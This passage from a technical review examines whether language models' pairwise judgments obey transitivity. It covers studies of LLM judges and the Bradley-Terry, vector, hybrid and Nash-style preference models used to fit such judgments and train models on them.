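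Yu and colleagues instead filter the data used to train the judge. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 systems and trained the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to judge answers using those verdicts. Before training, they identified groups of answers linked by preference cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. They ranked the answers in each group by number of wins and discarded every verdict that disagreed with the ranking, which left about 80% of the data. On answers from seven other systems, the share of answers in such groups fell from 64.3% for judges trained on all the data to 50.5% for judges trained on the filtered data. Discarding a random 20% had no comparable effect.

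The filtered judges were considerably more transitive than the unfiltered ones, but they agreed with people only slightly more often, on 67.1% of comparisons against 66.5%.

Brocai and Becker argue that this is expected because most violations come from pairs that hardly affect the ranking. A reversed verdict between two nearly equal texts changes the fitted scores very little, while one between texts that are far apart is strong evidence of an error. In their data, Gemma 3 4B's ranking of the reading passages correlated at 0.68 with the human ranking, almost the same as GPT-5.4 nano's 0.69, although Gemma had more than twice as many contradictions. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, the rate of contradictions predicted ranking accuracy only moderately (a correlation of −0.61, not significant after correction for multiple tests). Consistency between the two orders on pairs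 that people had rated far apart predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.90.

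## Whether one noisy ordering explains a language model's choices

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that when a language model's answers to the same comparison vary, it may be making errors around one order or drawing on several orders. Telling these apart requires estimates of choice probabilities, so researchers have to ask about the same items many times. The studies that come closest to doing so mostly ask about jokes, cities, gambles, films and people in need of help rather than model outputs, so their results may not carry over to judgments of chatbot answers.

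### The strong-transitivity deficit

The most direct test comes from Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and four questions:

- Which of two jokes is funnier?
- Which of two people should a runaway car hit? (The cases come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on self-driving cars.)
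- Which of two US cities has more inhabitants?
- Which of two isotopes has the longer half-life?

Each question had 50 items, or 1,225 pairs. The models judged every pair repeatedly, in both presentation orders and under four wordings of the instructions. The four wordings came from two phrasings, each used with and without a role, such as a professional comedian. Each option had a random letter as its label, so a preference for "A" could not favor any one item.

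To measure violations of the strong condition, Chawla and colleagues rank the items by their average win rate against all the others. For three items A, B and C in that order, the shortfall is

max(p(A,B), p(B,C)) − p(A,C),

or zero if this is negative. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 55% of the time, the shortfall is 0.15. The strong-transitivity deficit is the average shortfall over all 19,600 sets of three.

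Sampling noise alone can make the deficit positive. If all three true probabilities are 0.7, the strong condition holds, but about two thirds of the time the estimate for A over C will be lower than at least one of the other two, which produces a deficit. The researchers therefore need to know how large a deficit to expect from noise.

They estimate this by simulation. They first fit a curve that gives the probability of A beating B as a function of the gap between the two items' average win rates. The curve doesn't have to be logistic and may have any shape that never falls as the gap grows. They then simulate 1,000 datasets from the curve, each with as many comparisons as the real one, and check how often the simulated deficit is at least as large as the observed one.

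For nearly all combinations of model and question, the observed deficit was significantly larger than the simulated ones. The result held when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and presentation order separately. In those analyses, the observed deficit typically exceeded the simulated average by 0.01 to 0.09, with the largest excess on the moral dilemmas. The smallest excess, 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, was statistically significant, but one ordering describes those choices almost perfectly.

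The simulation uses the gap in average win rates to approximate the gap in scores, which works poorly when some items are far ahead of the rest. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, A has a score of 5, B has a score of 4, and the other 48 items have scores close to 0. A beats B 73% of the time, but their average win rates differ by only 0.02 because both beat nearly everything else. Two of the other items, with scores of 0.4 and −0.4, have average win rates about 0.19 apart, yet the better one wins only 69% of the time. No curve that rises with the gap in average win rates can fit both pairs. A rejection is therefore strong evidence against this family of curves, but somewhat weaker evidence against every score-difference model.

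### An order effect that survives the control

Analyzing each presentation order separately doesn't remove the order effect. The 50 items have a fixed list order, and in one half of the data the item earlier in the list always appears first in the pair. If a model favors the first option, it will favor items near the top of the list in that half, and this can violate strong stochastic transitivity even when the model has one fixed score for each item.

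Suppose A, B and C have scores of 1.5, 0.5 and 0, the model adds 1 to the score of whichever option comes first, and each pair is shown in the list order A, C, B. Under the logistic formula, A beats C 92% of the time and C beats B 62% of the time. The strong condition requires A to beat B at least 92% of the time, but it does so only 88% of the time. If the researcher instead averages each pair over both orders, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 77% of the time, which satisfies the condition.

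Pooling the data averages over both orders, which controls for a constant order effect, but it also mixes four wordings that could themselves produce different rankings. The separate analyses control for differences in wording. Averaging the two orders within each wording would control for both. Chawla and colleagues describe an order-averaged matrix, but they tabulate results for one order at a time. Both kinds of analysis reject the strong condition almost everywhere, so neither artifact alone is likely to explain all the rejections. The order effect still makes the size of the excess hard to interpret.

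### One ordering with uneven noise

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the models' choices. Their test doesn't show this, because strong stochastic transitivity can fail while the majority relation still ranks every item. They do give one example of a loop, in which GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But they chose this set of three from 19,600 as an illustration, and they don't test for majority cycles or report how many the matrices contain.

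Their argument also depends on what counts as noise. They state that the strong condition holds for all random utility models, in which each item has a score plus random noise and the higher total wins. This is true under their definition, which requires the noise to be independent and to have the same distribution for every item, but not in general. Efron's dice have independent noise with unequal distributions, and they violate even the weak condition.

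Unequal noise is a natural assumption for questions of fact, because a model may know some cities much better than others. Suppose its estimates of three cities' sizes average 1.0 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, on some scale, and vary around those averages according to a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 3 for A and 0.2 for the other two, then:

- A beats B 57% of the time.
- B beats C 96% of the time.
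- A beats C 63% of the time.

The shortfall is 0.33, several times larger than any average excess in the study, even though the model has a single ordering and is merely unsure about A. The moderate condition always holds with normal noise of this kind, because the standard deviations of the differences behave like the distances in Halff's formula.

Similarity between items could have the same effect, as in the corrected-typo example. The people in the moral dilemmas differ in age, sex, profession and whether they are crossing legally, so some pairs differ in one respect and others in several. Testing moderate stochastic transitivity would help, since both explanations predict that it holds. One column of the published results is labeled MST, but it measures departures from a product rule like Luce's, which characterizes the Bradley-Terry model, and doesn't test moderate stochastic transitivity.

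### Fitting several orderings

Chawla and colleagues' own explanation is that a language model has learned from millions of authors with incompatible values, and that its answers draw on several coherent orderings. They call this a "parliament of thoughts". Their statistical model, a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, has up to five sets of scores. For each choice it draws set k with probability π(k), then either tosses a coin, with probability α(k), or applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the scores in that set:

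p(A,B) = Σ π(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × σ(s(k,A) − s(k,B))],

where σ is the logistic function and the sum runs over the sets. The coin toss is there because models sometimes decline to choose, or state that they are picking at random.

They summarize each fit by an effective number of orderings, which is exp(−Σ π(k) ln π(k)). Two equally common sets of scores give 2. Weights of 59%, 26% and 15% give about 2.6, because the third set counts for less. These are the results for the moral dilemmas, next to the typical excess deficit with wording and order fixed:

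| Chooser | Excess deficit | Effective number of orderings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.026 | 3.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.033 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.039 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.078 | 4.89 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.086 | 2.85 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.086 | 1.93 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.092 | 2.43 |
| People | not reported | 2.57 |

Models with more orderings don't have larger deficits, as one might expect if several orderings caused the violations. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.2. That isn't decisive with only seven models, particularly since two orderings that disagree about everything can produce a larger deficit than four that nearly agree. Gemma 4 31B is harder to explain, because its moral choices violate the strong condition by more than noise would predict, even though the mixture model finds only one ordering behind them. The same is true of eight of the 28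 combinations of model and question. One set of Bradley-Terry scores always satisfies the strong condition, even with coin tosses added, so something other than several orderings must cause the violations in those cases. An order effect is one candidate, because it largely averages out in the pooled data that the mixture model uses.

To check that the extra scores weren't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the hidden win rates. They repeated this until every pair had been hidden once. In most cases the mixture predicted as well as or better than a single set of scores. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

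The improvement is good evidence against the plain Bradley-Terry model. It is weaker evidence for several orderings, because the only competitors were Bradley-Terry models with and without coin tosses. None allowed for similarity, unequal noise or another link function. A mixture can improve predictions even when all its sets of scores rank the items identically. Suppose that neighboring items in a ranking differ by 0.5 in one set and by 5 in another, and the model draws each set half the time. An item then beats its neighbor 81% of the time and the next item down 87% of the time, whereas Bradley-Terry would predict 95% from the two results of 81%. The mixture fits these figures exactly and counts two orderings, although there is only one. (Sets that agree on the ranking can't violate the strong condition, however, so this could explain only the better predictions and not the deficit.)

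Even a correct mixture may not reveal which orderings a language model has. If every entry in a preference matrix is one half, the model may be switching equally between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A. It may also be switching equally between B, A, C and C, A, B, or it may have no preferences. Birnbaum's method for people examines whole blocks of answers, but it doesn't help here because each question starts a fresh conversation. The win rates contain all the available information, and repeating the questions only makes them more precise. The estimated orderings therefore depend partly on the assumption that each one has a Bradley-Terry form.

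Chawla and colleagues concede that their method can't distinguish several orderings from correlated noise, in which the scores of related items rise and fall together. For example, a model's concern for children and its concern for pregnant women might both be high on one occasion and low on the next. They also say that the orderings haven't been independently validated, and suggest looking for evidence in models' written reasoning or internal activity. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five, so estimates near five, such as 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1, are less reliable.

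### What the orderings look like

The human data come from people who answered the original Moral Machine questions. The most common of the three human orderings, with a weight of 59%, spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. A second, with 26%, spares doctors and executives instead. The third has the remaining 15%. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the most common human one, with a correlation of 0.68.

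The effective number for people, 2.57, is within the range for the models, but it means something different. The human answers come from many people, each of whom may have only one ordering, as in Condorcet's example. A language model's orderings, if they exist, all belong to one system.

When the questions are factual, a model's several orderings can hardly reflect different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its estimated orderings, which have a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the most common one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. The pattern also fits the unequal-noise account, in which the model has one ordering but its judgments of Denver are very noisy. However, noise with a single peak would put Denver in the middle more often than at the two extremes.

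### Llama models and Tversky's gambles

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested the two conditions that Chawla and colleagues left out, but on older models. The study gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 five sets of five gambles, of the kind psychologists had used on people. Three of the sets were based on Tversky's 1969 experiments. Half of the models were base models, which only continue a text, and half were chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to answer users.

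Each language model judged each pair of gambles 20 times, ten in each order, in each of six formats. The formats showed the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage, and the prize as a bare number, with a dollar sign or with the word "dollars". For every combination of language model, gamble set and format, the researchers computed two Bayes factors. These compared weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings, separately, with a statistical model that allows any choice probabilities.

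Of the 600 Bayes factors, only 11 were substantial evidence against transitivity. Ten were against the mixture of rankings and one was against the weak condition. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the chance of winning was written as a percentage and the prize with a dollar sign, so the format could matter even though the gambles stayed the same.

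These results don't conflict with Chawla and colleagues' because Song and colleagues didn't test the strong condition. A good result for the mixture of rankings also doesn't show that a model has several orderings. With five items, every matrix that satisfies the moderate condition fits some mixture, so choices based on one ordering with similarity effects would also fit a mixture.

A language model with no preferences between the gambles would also do well on this test. If it always picked whichever gamble came first, every entry in its preference matrix would be one half after averaging over both orders. Only about 5% of all possible matrices for five items fit a mixture of rankings, but nearly all matrices close to one half do, so the Bayes factor would be close to 20 in favor of the mixture. For the weak condition it would be about 1, which is inconclusive, because small deviations from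 one half form loops as often as coin tosses would. Song and colleagues found that the mixture was the better of the two transitive models in most cases, and most consistently for the base models. They combined the two orders before the analysis, so their results don't show how much of this came from real preferences and how much from position.

### Ranking people for housing and emergency care

Pokharel and colleagues had models rank a large group twice and compared the two rankings. The items were records of real people: 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people seeking help with homelessness in St. Louis, and 500 patients in a Boston emergency department. The models decided which of two households was more vulnerable or which of two patients a doctor should see first. In each run, a model judged a random 40% of the pairs, once each, and an algorithm turned the results into a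 ranking.

The models were small versions of Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The clearest results are for families. The first column of figures below is the coefficient of consistency, which is higher when there are fewer loops, and the second is the Kendall correlation between the rankings from two runs:

| Model | Consistency within a run | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.867 | 0.880 |
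| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.815 | 0.885 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.793 | 0.930 |

Llama formed the fewest loops, about 3.3% of sets of three compared with 5.2% for Qwen. But Qwen's ranking was more stable, with 3.5% of pairs changing order between the two runs compared with 6.0% for Llama. Llama also had the fewest loops in the other three groups, and Qwen always had the most stable ranking, though sometimes by a negligible margin. For emergency patients, the three correlations were between 0.895 and 0.897, effectively a tie with only two runs.

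If loops came only from random errors around one ordering, and the errors followed the same pattern in each model, the model with the most loops should also have the least stable ranking. The results for families therefore suggest that the models make different kinds of errors. Some of Qwen's loops may be systematic, since a model that makes the same contradictory choices every time produces many loops and a stable ranking. But the models could also differ in which pairs produce the most errors. The data don't show whether the same loops recur, because each pair received at most one judgment per run and the two runs mostly covered different pairs. Repeating all the comparisons in a few hundred sets of three would show whether they do.

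Some contradictions may also have come from how the models' answers were interpreted. The models sometimes named one person in the decision line but argued for the other in the explanation, so the researchers used another language model to work out which choice was meant.

Pokharel and colleagues' second argument against a simple noisy ordering doesn't rule one out, because such an ordering would also produce the pattern they found. In a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores, the share of sets of three that form loops falls toward zero as the number of items grows, while in their data it stayed roughly constant. Each new item in the model extends the range of scores, so a typical set of three is further apart and easier to rank. In the real data, the researchers varied the number of items by drawing random subsets of the same people, which leaves the range unchanged. A random set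 of three from a random subset is equivalent to a random set of three from the whole group, so the expected loop rate is the same for any subset size, whatever produced the choices.

### Film preferences

In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) tested the most recent commercial models in this group of studies. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of two films each preferred. Each model made 20,000 comparisons among 200 films. Depending on the model, between 3.8% and 12.7% of the sets of three films formed loops. When Jee and Shaw simulated choices from the fitted Bradley-Terry scores, 16.1% to 19.9% of the sets formed loops. The real choices were thus more consistent than one noisy ordering of the Bradley-Terry kind predicts.

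This is mostly a result of how they sampled. They set the temperature to zero, so each model nearly always gave its most probable answer, and 96 to 100% of repeated answers were the same. If a film usually beats similar films, the Bradley-Terry model might give it a 70% chance against each of them, when the language model may in fact always prefer it to some and never to others. Simulating from such probabilities adds randomness that the real answers don't have. Because the real answers vary so little, random sampling can't explain the loops that remain. They must come from stable cycles or from the order of the two films, which the researchers drew at random for each question, and the reported rates don't separate these causes.

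The study's results on wording are clearer. Three wordings, "prefer", "like more" and "closer to your taste", produced similar rankings within each of the four models tested, with average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. Repeated runs with one wording had about the same average correlations, 0.83 to 0.93, so these paraphrases did little to change the order. But when Jee and Shaw asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, the correlation with the other rankings fell to about 0.3. Pooling answers to these two kinds of question would mix very different orderings, even if the model followed a single ordering for each question.

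## Fitting scores and training models when the condition fails

Developers usually fit Bradley-Terry scores to pairwise judgments whether or not the judgments satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. When the judgments violate it, the scores preserve only some of the preferences.

### What a fit preserves

At the best Bradley-Terry fit, every item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. In a balanced dataset, where every pair is compared equally often, the higher-scored of two items has a higher predicted win rate against every third item and is predicted to win more than half of their direct comparisons, so its total is higher too. The scores therefore rank the items by total wins, which voting theorists call the Borda count. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) credits the connection between the Borda count and reward models to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

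In Condorcet's cycle, every item wins 2/3 of its comparisons with one opponent and 1/3 with the other, so all three have the same total wins and the same fitted score. The model therefore predicts one half for every pair, just as it would if all three pairs were tied.

If the data are unbalanced, the fit does rank the items, but the order depends on how often the developer compared each pair. Suppose the same raters judge A against B 100 times, B against C 100 times, and C against A only 10 times. The fit puts A first and C last, and predicts that A beats C 74% of the time, although C wins two thirds of those comparisons.

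### A majority ranking that the scores reverse

A fit can also go against the majority when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time, A beats C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. The majority ranking is A, B, C. But A's win rates add up to 1.02, B's to 1.48 and C's to 0.50, so a balanced fit puts B first:

| | Actual probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| **A over B** | 0.51 | 0.33 |
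| **A over C** | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| **B over C** | 0.99 | 0.81 |

These preferences satisfy the weak and moderate conditions but fail the strong one, which would require A to beat C at least 99% of the time. If the strong condition held, this reversal could not happen in balanced data. An item that beats another would also do at least as well against every third item, by Ryan's substitution rule, so it would have more total wins.

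The corrected typo has a similar effect. A and B tied. A′, the corrected version of A, beat A 95% of the time and B 52% of the time. A balanced fit to all three answers predicts that B beats A 65% of the time, only because A lost so often to A′. Without A′ in the dataset, A and B would have equal scores.

Liu and colleagues proved that majority cycles become almost certain among many randomly ranked responses. They also give an example with five raters and no cycle. Two raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other three rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others by 3 to 2. But all five raters prefer A to B, so A has more total wins than C, and the fit puts A first.

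Whether this is a mistake depends on what the scores are for. A is nobody's last choice, while two of the five raters put C last, so A could be a sensible compromise. In the example with percentages, B beats an opponent drawn at random from the other two 74% of the time, while A does so 51% of the time. The fit gives the right answer if the aim is a high average win rate, but the wrong one if the aim is to follow the majority on each pair.

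### What each task requires

Different uses of pairwise data need different conditions:

| Task | Condition that is enough |
|---|---|
| Name the likelier winner of every pair from one ranking | Weak |
| Find an item that no other beats by much, in a single pass | Moderate |
| Recover the majority ranking from total wins in balanced data | Strong |
| Get the same order from every baseline | Strong |
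| Calculate p(A,C) from p(A,B) and p(B,C) | A score-difference model with a known F |

The moderate condition lets a developer find a response that no other beats more than 55% of the time in a single pass. The developer keeps one response as the current best, tests each new response against it, and replaces it only if the new one wins more than 55% of the time. Under the moderate condition, a response rejected early cannot beat a later best by more than that margin. Suppose E is rejected because it beats the current best, R, only 52% of the time, and S later replaces R by winning 60%. If E beat S more than 55% of the time, the condition would require E to beat R more than 55% of the time as well, which contradicts the 52% result.

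The weak condition gives no such protection. E could beat S 90% of the time, S could beat R 60% of the time, and E could still beat R only 52% of the time. The single pass would then keep S instead of E. To be safe, the developer would have to go back over the dismissed responses, in the worst case until nearly every pair has been tested. For 100 responses, a single pass takes 99 tests, while testing every pair takes 4,950. If each test needs 1,000 judgments, the total rises from 99,000 judgments to almost five million.

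Estimating the whole preference matrix is even harder, because the size of every probability matters. Makhijani and Ugander describe a 2015 result by Chatterjee for matrices that satisfy the strong condition. His estimator has an expected mean squared error of at most a constant times n^(−1/3), where n is the number of items, so the bound halves when the number of items grows eightfold. It does not assume a particular F. Without transitivity there is no such guarantee, and the results for other pairs provide no information about a pair that nobody has compared.

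### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues argue that training on human feedback works so well, even though its scores can contradict the majority, because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, so a response's win rates add up to the number of opponents it beat. If the labels form a ranking, the fitted scores reproduce it. If one response beats all the others, it comes first, even if there is a loop among the lower ones.

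The theorem is correct, but its "majority" for each pair is a single recorded label. Suppose each pair in the 51%, 51% and 99% example gets one label. B wins both of its comparisons 49% of the time, A wins both of its own only 26% of the time, and the labels form a loop in almost all the remaining cases. The fit follows the labels every time, yet it puts B first nearly twice as often as A, even though a majority of the population prefers A to each of the other responses.

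The theorem also assumes that every response can have its own score. A reward model, however, is a single network that scores all responses to all prompts, so labels on similar pairs influence one another much as repeated labels on one pair would. As a result, the scores could again order responses by total wins. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that if the reward is a linear function of its parameters, training can produce a reward that contradicts even a unanimous preference.

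For data with several labels per pair, they propose training only on the majority label for each pair. The fit then ranks responses by how many majorities they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the example, A comes first with two majorities to B's one. Three responses in a majority cycle still get equal scores.

The method counts a 51% majority as much as a 99% one, which makes it sensitive to noise in close pairs. If 51% of the population prefers A to B, a sample needs about 6,800 raters to have a 95% chance of showing a majority for A. With five raters per pair, the majority in a close pair is nearly random.

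### Vectors instead of scores

A model can represent cycles if it gives each response more than one number. Such models are older than chatbots. Duan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*, fitted one to elections and online games. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, apply the idea to language models. A network reads a prompt and a response and returns a vector instead of a score. In the simplest version the vector has two coordinates, x and y, and the log-odds of A over B are

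x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B).

This equals the length of A's vector times the length of B's vector times the sine of the angle from A to B, measured counterclockwise. A response therefore beats those that lie up to half a turn counterclockwise from it. If A, B and C are spaced 120 degrees apart in counterclockwise order, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With vectors of length 0.89, each beats the next two thirds of the time, as in Condorcet's example.

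The Bradley-Terry model is a special case. If every response has the same y, say 1, the formula reduces to x(A) − x(B), a difference of two scores. Zhang and colleagues also prove that with enough coordinates the model can reproduce any preference matrix that contains no zeros or ones.

Other models that allow cycles take two responses together as input and predict which one people prefer. Comparing every pair among 100 responses this way takes 4,950 model runs, or 9,900 to cover both orders, while the vector model processes each response once. The vector model's prediction also doesn't depend on the order of the responses, because swapping A and B only changes the sign of the formula's result.

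To test whether the model could learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues made four datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Each dataset contains a loop through three of these criteria, such as honesty to truthfulness to helpfulness and back to honesty. The vector model predicted 100% of the choices correctly, compared with 50.0% to 62.9% for a Bradley-Terry reward model.

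These loops come from switching criteria between pairs, and a later paper on the same kind of data calls them synthetic. The test therefore shows that the vector model can represent a cycle but gives no evidence that raters produce cycles. Zhang and colleagues also compare the Bradley-Terry model to random guessing, which is too harsh. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a loop, so if all three count equally, no scalar score can do better than 66.7%. Three of the four Bradley-Terry results were between 61.6% and 62.9%.

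On RewardBench, a benchmark where a reward model picks the better of two answers, the vector model averaged 82.29% and the Bradley-Terry model 74.85% when both were trained from Gemma-2B-it, a small model from Google. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was only 1.34 points. These are the best results from four vector sizes, though every size beat Bradley-Terry. Scalar scores can fit any set of pairs that share no answers, so the gain must come from something other than cycles, such as easier training or the way the model adjusts the strength of its preferences to the prompt.

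Zhang and colleagues then used both kinds of model to train Llama-3-8B over three rounds, with two training methods and two sizes of preference model. After the third round, training with the vector model gave a higher plain win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.1 points. But the answers were also 17 to 65% longer, and the length-corrected win rate was lower in all four, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. The higher plain win rates are therefore weak evidence of better answers.

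### A score plus a cyclic part

With two coordinates, the vector model can't represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. The vectors of three responses in a cycle are spread over more than half a turn, and a response beats only those within half a turn of it in one direction. Yet one excellent answer might well beat three mediocre ones that form a cycle because each has a different weakness. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that four coordinates are enough to represent such a winner for some cycles, but that for any fixed number of coordinates there is a cycle for which the model can't represent one.

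Their hybrid model adds a score back in. The log-odds of A over B are

r(A) − r(B) + cyclic term,

where r is an ordinary reward and the cyclic term is the vector formula. This resembles the Hodge decomposition. The excellent answer gets a high reward, and the vectors only have to describe the loop among the other three.

Huang and colleagues tested this on synthetic data from UltraFeedback in which three responses form a loop and a fourth beats them all. The models first learned which response was best, which brought them to about 75% accuracy, as expected if they got the three comparisons with the winner right and guessed the other three. All except the vector model with two coordinates then learned the loop. The hybrid finished the first stage faster than the vector model with four coordinates and ended with higher accuracy.

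The results on ordinary benchmarks are much closer. On RewardBench 2, which asks for the best of four answers in most of its tests, the averages were:

| Preference model | Gemma-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| Vectors, two coordinates | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| Vectors, four coordinates | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| Hybrid, score plus two coordinates | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Hybrid, score plus four coordinates | 57.12 | 70.67 |

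With Gemma, the best hybrid was 1.23 points ahead of the best vector model and 1.70 ahead of Bradley-Terry. With Llama, it was 0.85 points ahead of Bradley-Terry, which did slightly better than both vector models. Small design choices mattered about as much. When Huang and colleagues removed individual components from the hybrid, its average with Llama ranged from 69.98 to 71.25, and a version without the usual limit on vector length scored highest.

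They also point to the hybrid's lead on questions with several equally good answers. With Llama, the hybrid scored 74.51% and Bradley-Terry scored 73.53%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 102 questions, which would make the lead one question.

The vector part of the trained hybrid also doesn't measure how cyclic the preferences are. It could do so only if the vectors averaged to zero, but in the one case Huang and colleagues report, the average was about (0.13, −0.51). They acknowledge that the vectors may also have captured some of the ranking.

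### Training towards a mixed policy

Reward-based training pushes a language model towards the response with the highest score, but if the preferences form a cycle, raters prefer another response to that one. Liu and colleagues describe a different approach, usually called Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. It treats training as a game between two policies. A policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Each policy draws a response, and the one that raters prefer wins. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues place a 2024 method by Swamy and colleagues in the same family.

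Rock, paper, scissors is the simplest example. A policy that always plays rock loses every round to paper. Suppose instead that a policy plays rock with probability r, paper with probability p and scissors with probability s, and count a tie as half a win. Its average results are:

- p + r/2 against an opponent who always plays rock
- s + p/2 against an opponent who always plays paper
- r + s/2 against an opponent who always plays scissors

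For the policy to be unbeatable, all three must be at least one half. But they add up to 1.5 × (r + p + s) = 1.5, so each must be exactly one half, and the only solution is r = p = s = 1/3. The same mix is the answer for Condorcet's cycle.

If the majorities differ, the unbeatable policy mixes the answers unevenly. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. The unbeatable policy then gives A and B with probability 1/6 each and C with probability 2/3, and it wins 50% of the time against every opponent. A balanced Bradley-Terry fit scores A highest because A has the most total wins, so a model trained only to maximize this score would always answer A. An opponent who always answered C would beat that model 60% of the time.

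Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no exact ties, the best policy always gives the same response when one response beats all the others, and mixes responses otherwise. They present mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, since a model that varies its answers doesn't serve only one group. But if 51% of raters prefer A and 49% prefer B, the best policy always answers A. Xiao and colleagues suggest instead that the model should match the split, giving two responses 60% and 40% of the time if raters prefer them 60% to 40%. They prove that probabilities can match every pair in this way only if the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model.

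Training usually approaches the unbeatable policy by self-play. The method that Huang and colleagues build on multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × w) in every round, where w is the response's average win rate against the current policy and η sets the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The win rates are 50% for rock, 62.5% for paper and 37.5% for scissors. With η = 1, the next policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 28% and scissors 22%. As paper becomes more common, scissors wins more, and the policy can keep cycling among the three.

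Huang and colleagues therefore prove their guarantee for the average of the policies from all rounds. The distance between this average and the unbeatable policy shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. In their experiments, both they and Zhang and colleagues trained for three rounds and reported their main results for individual rounds. Developers also add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which changes the solution.

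The experiments don't isolate the benefit of a mixed policy. Both teams used self-play with Bradley-Terry scores as well as with the richer preference models, so their comparisons varied the source of preferences but not the kind of training. Their main benchmarks also measure the win rate against a fixed opponent. Some single response always does at least as well against that opponent as any mix of responses, so these benchmarks can't measure how hard a policy is to beat in general.

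Huang and colleagues got their best results from a method that changes the preferences during training by reweighting their score and cyclic parts. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, it reached a win rate of 46.8% after three rounds with Gemma as the preference model, compared with 40.9% for Bradley-Terry scores and 42.1% for the vector model. In the first round, the method gives the score part double weight and the cyclic part no weight. In the third round, the weights are about 1.58 and 0.42, so the score still counts for much more.

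### The case for keeping one score

A single score per item makes fitting easy. The Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, for example, is concave in the scores, so a procedure that keeps improving the fit will end up at the best one. Makhijani and Ugander consider models that give each item its own set of parameters and calculate p(A,B) from the parameters of A and B with one formula. They prove that if such a model can represent a majority cycle, its log-likelihood isn't concave.

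If log f is concave, the formula f cannot give A over B, B over C and C over A probabilities that are all above one half. If it did, we could average the three pairs of parameters. Each item appears once in first place and once in second place, so both places in the averaged pair would hold the average of the parameters of A, B and C. An item compared with an exact copy of itself wins half the time, so f must give one half for this pair. But because log f is concave, its value for the averaged pair is at least the average of its values for the three original pairs, which are all above log(1/2). So f would also have to be above one half, which is a contradiction.

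This matters most for leaderboards, where each model has its own score. A reward model is a neural network, so its training problem isn't concave in the network's weights even with the Bradley-Terry formula, and the developer loses no guarantee by switching to vectors. For small sets of items, fitting a separate probability for every pair also gets around the theorem. These probabilities are easy to fit and can represent any cycle, but they can't predict a result for a pair without data.

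Richer models also need data to estimate their extra parameters. Makhijani and Ugander note that Blade-Chest, an earlier vector model for games, improved only modestly on Bradley-Terry when it had a few dimensions. It did well when the number of dimensions grew with the number of players, which brings the number of parameters close to the number of pairs. Bakshi and colleagues found that models that allow cycles predicted new Arena votes hardly any better than scores did.

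However, average accuracy can understate what a score misses. Duan and colleagues give an invented example with five players, eight pairs and 96 games. A transitive model predicts the wrong favorite in two pairs, but its accuracy is 64.6%, only two points below that of a model that gets every favorite right, because those two pairs account for just six games. The errors would matter to someone betting on one of those pairs. But each of the two pairs split its three games 2 to 1, the closest possible result, so the cycle could easily be chance.

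A developer can keep the scores and check for pairs where they are misleading. In the example with a majority ranking of A, B, C, the fitted probability of A over B is 0.33, while the observed frequency would be close to 0.51. With a few hundred judgments per pair, that gap is far too large to be noise. The developer could then report the observed frequency for that pair next to the scores, or train on majority labels, without fitting a model of cycles.
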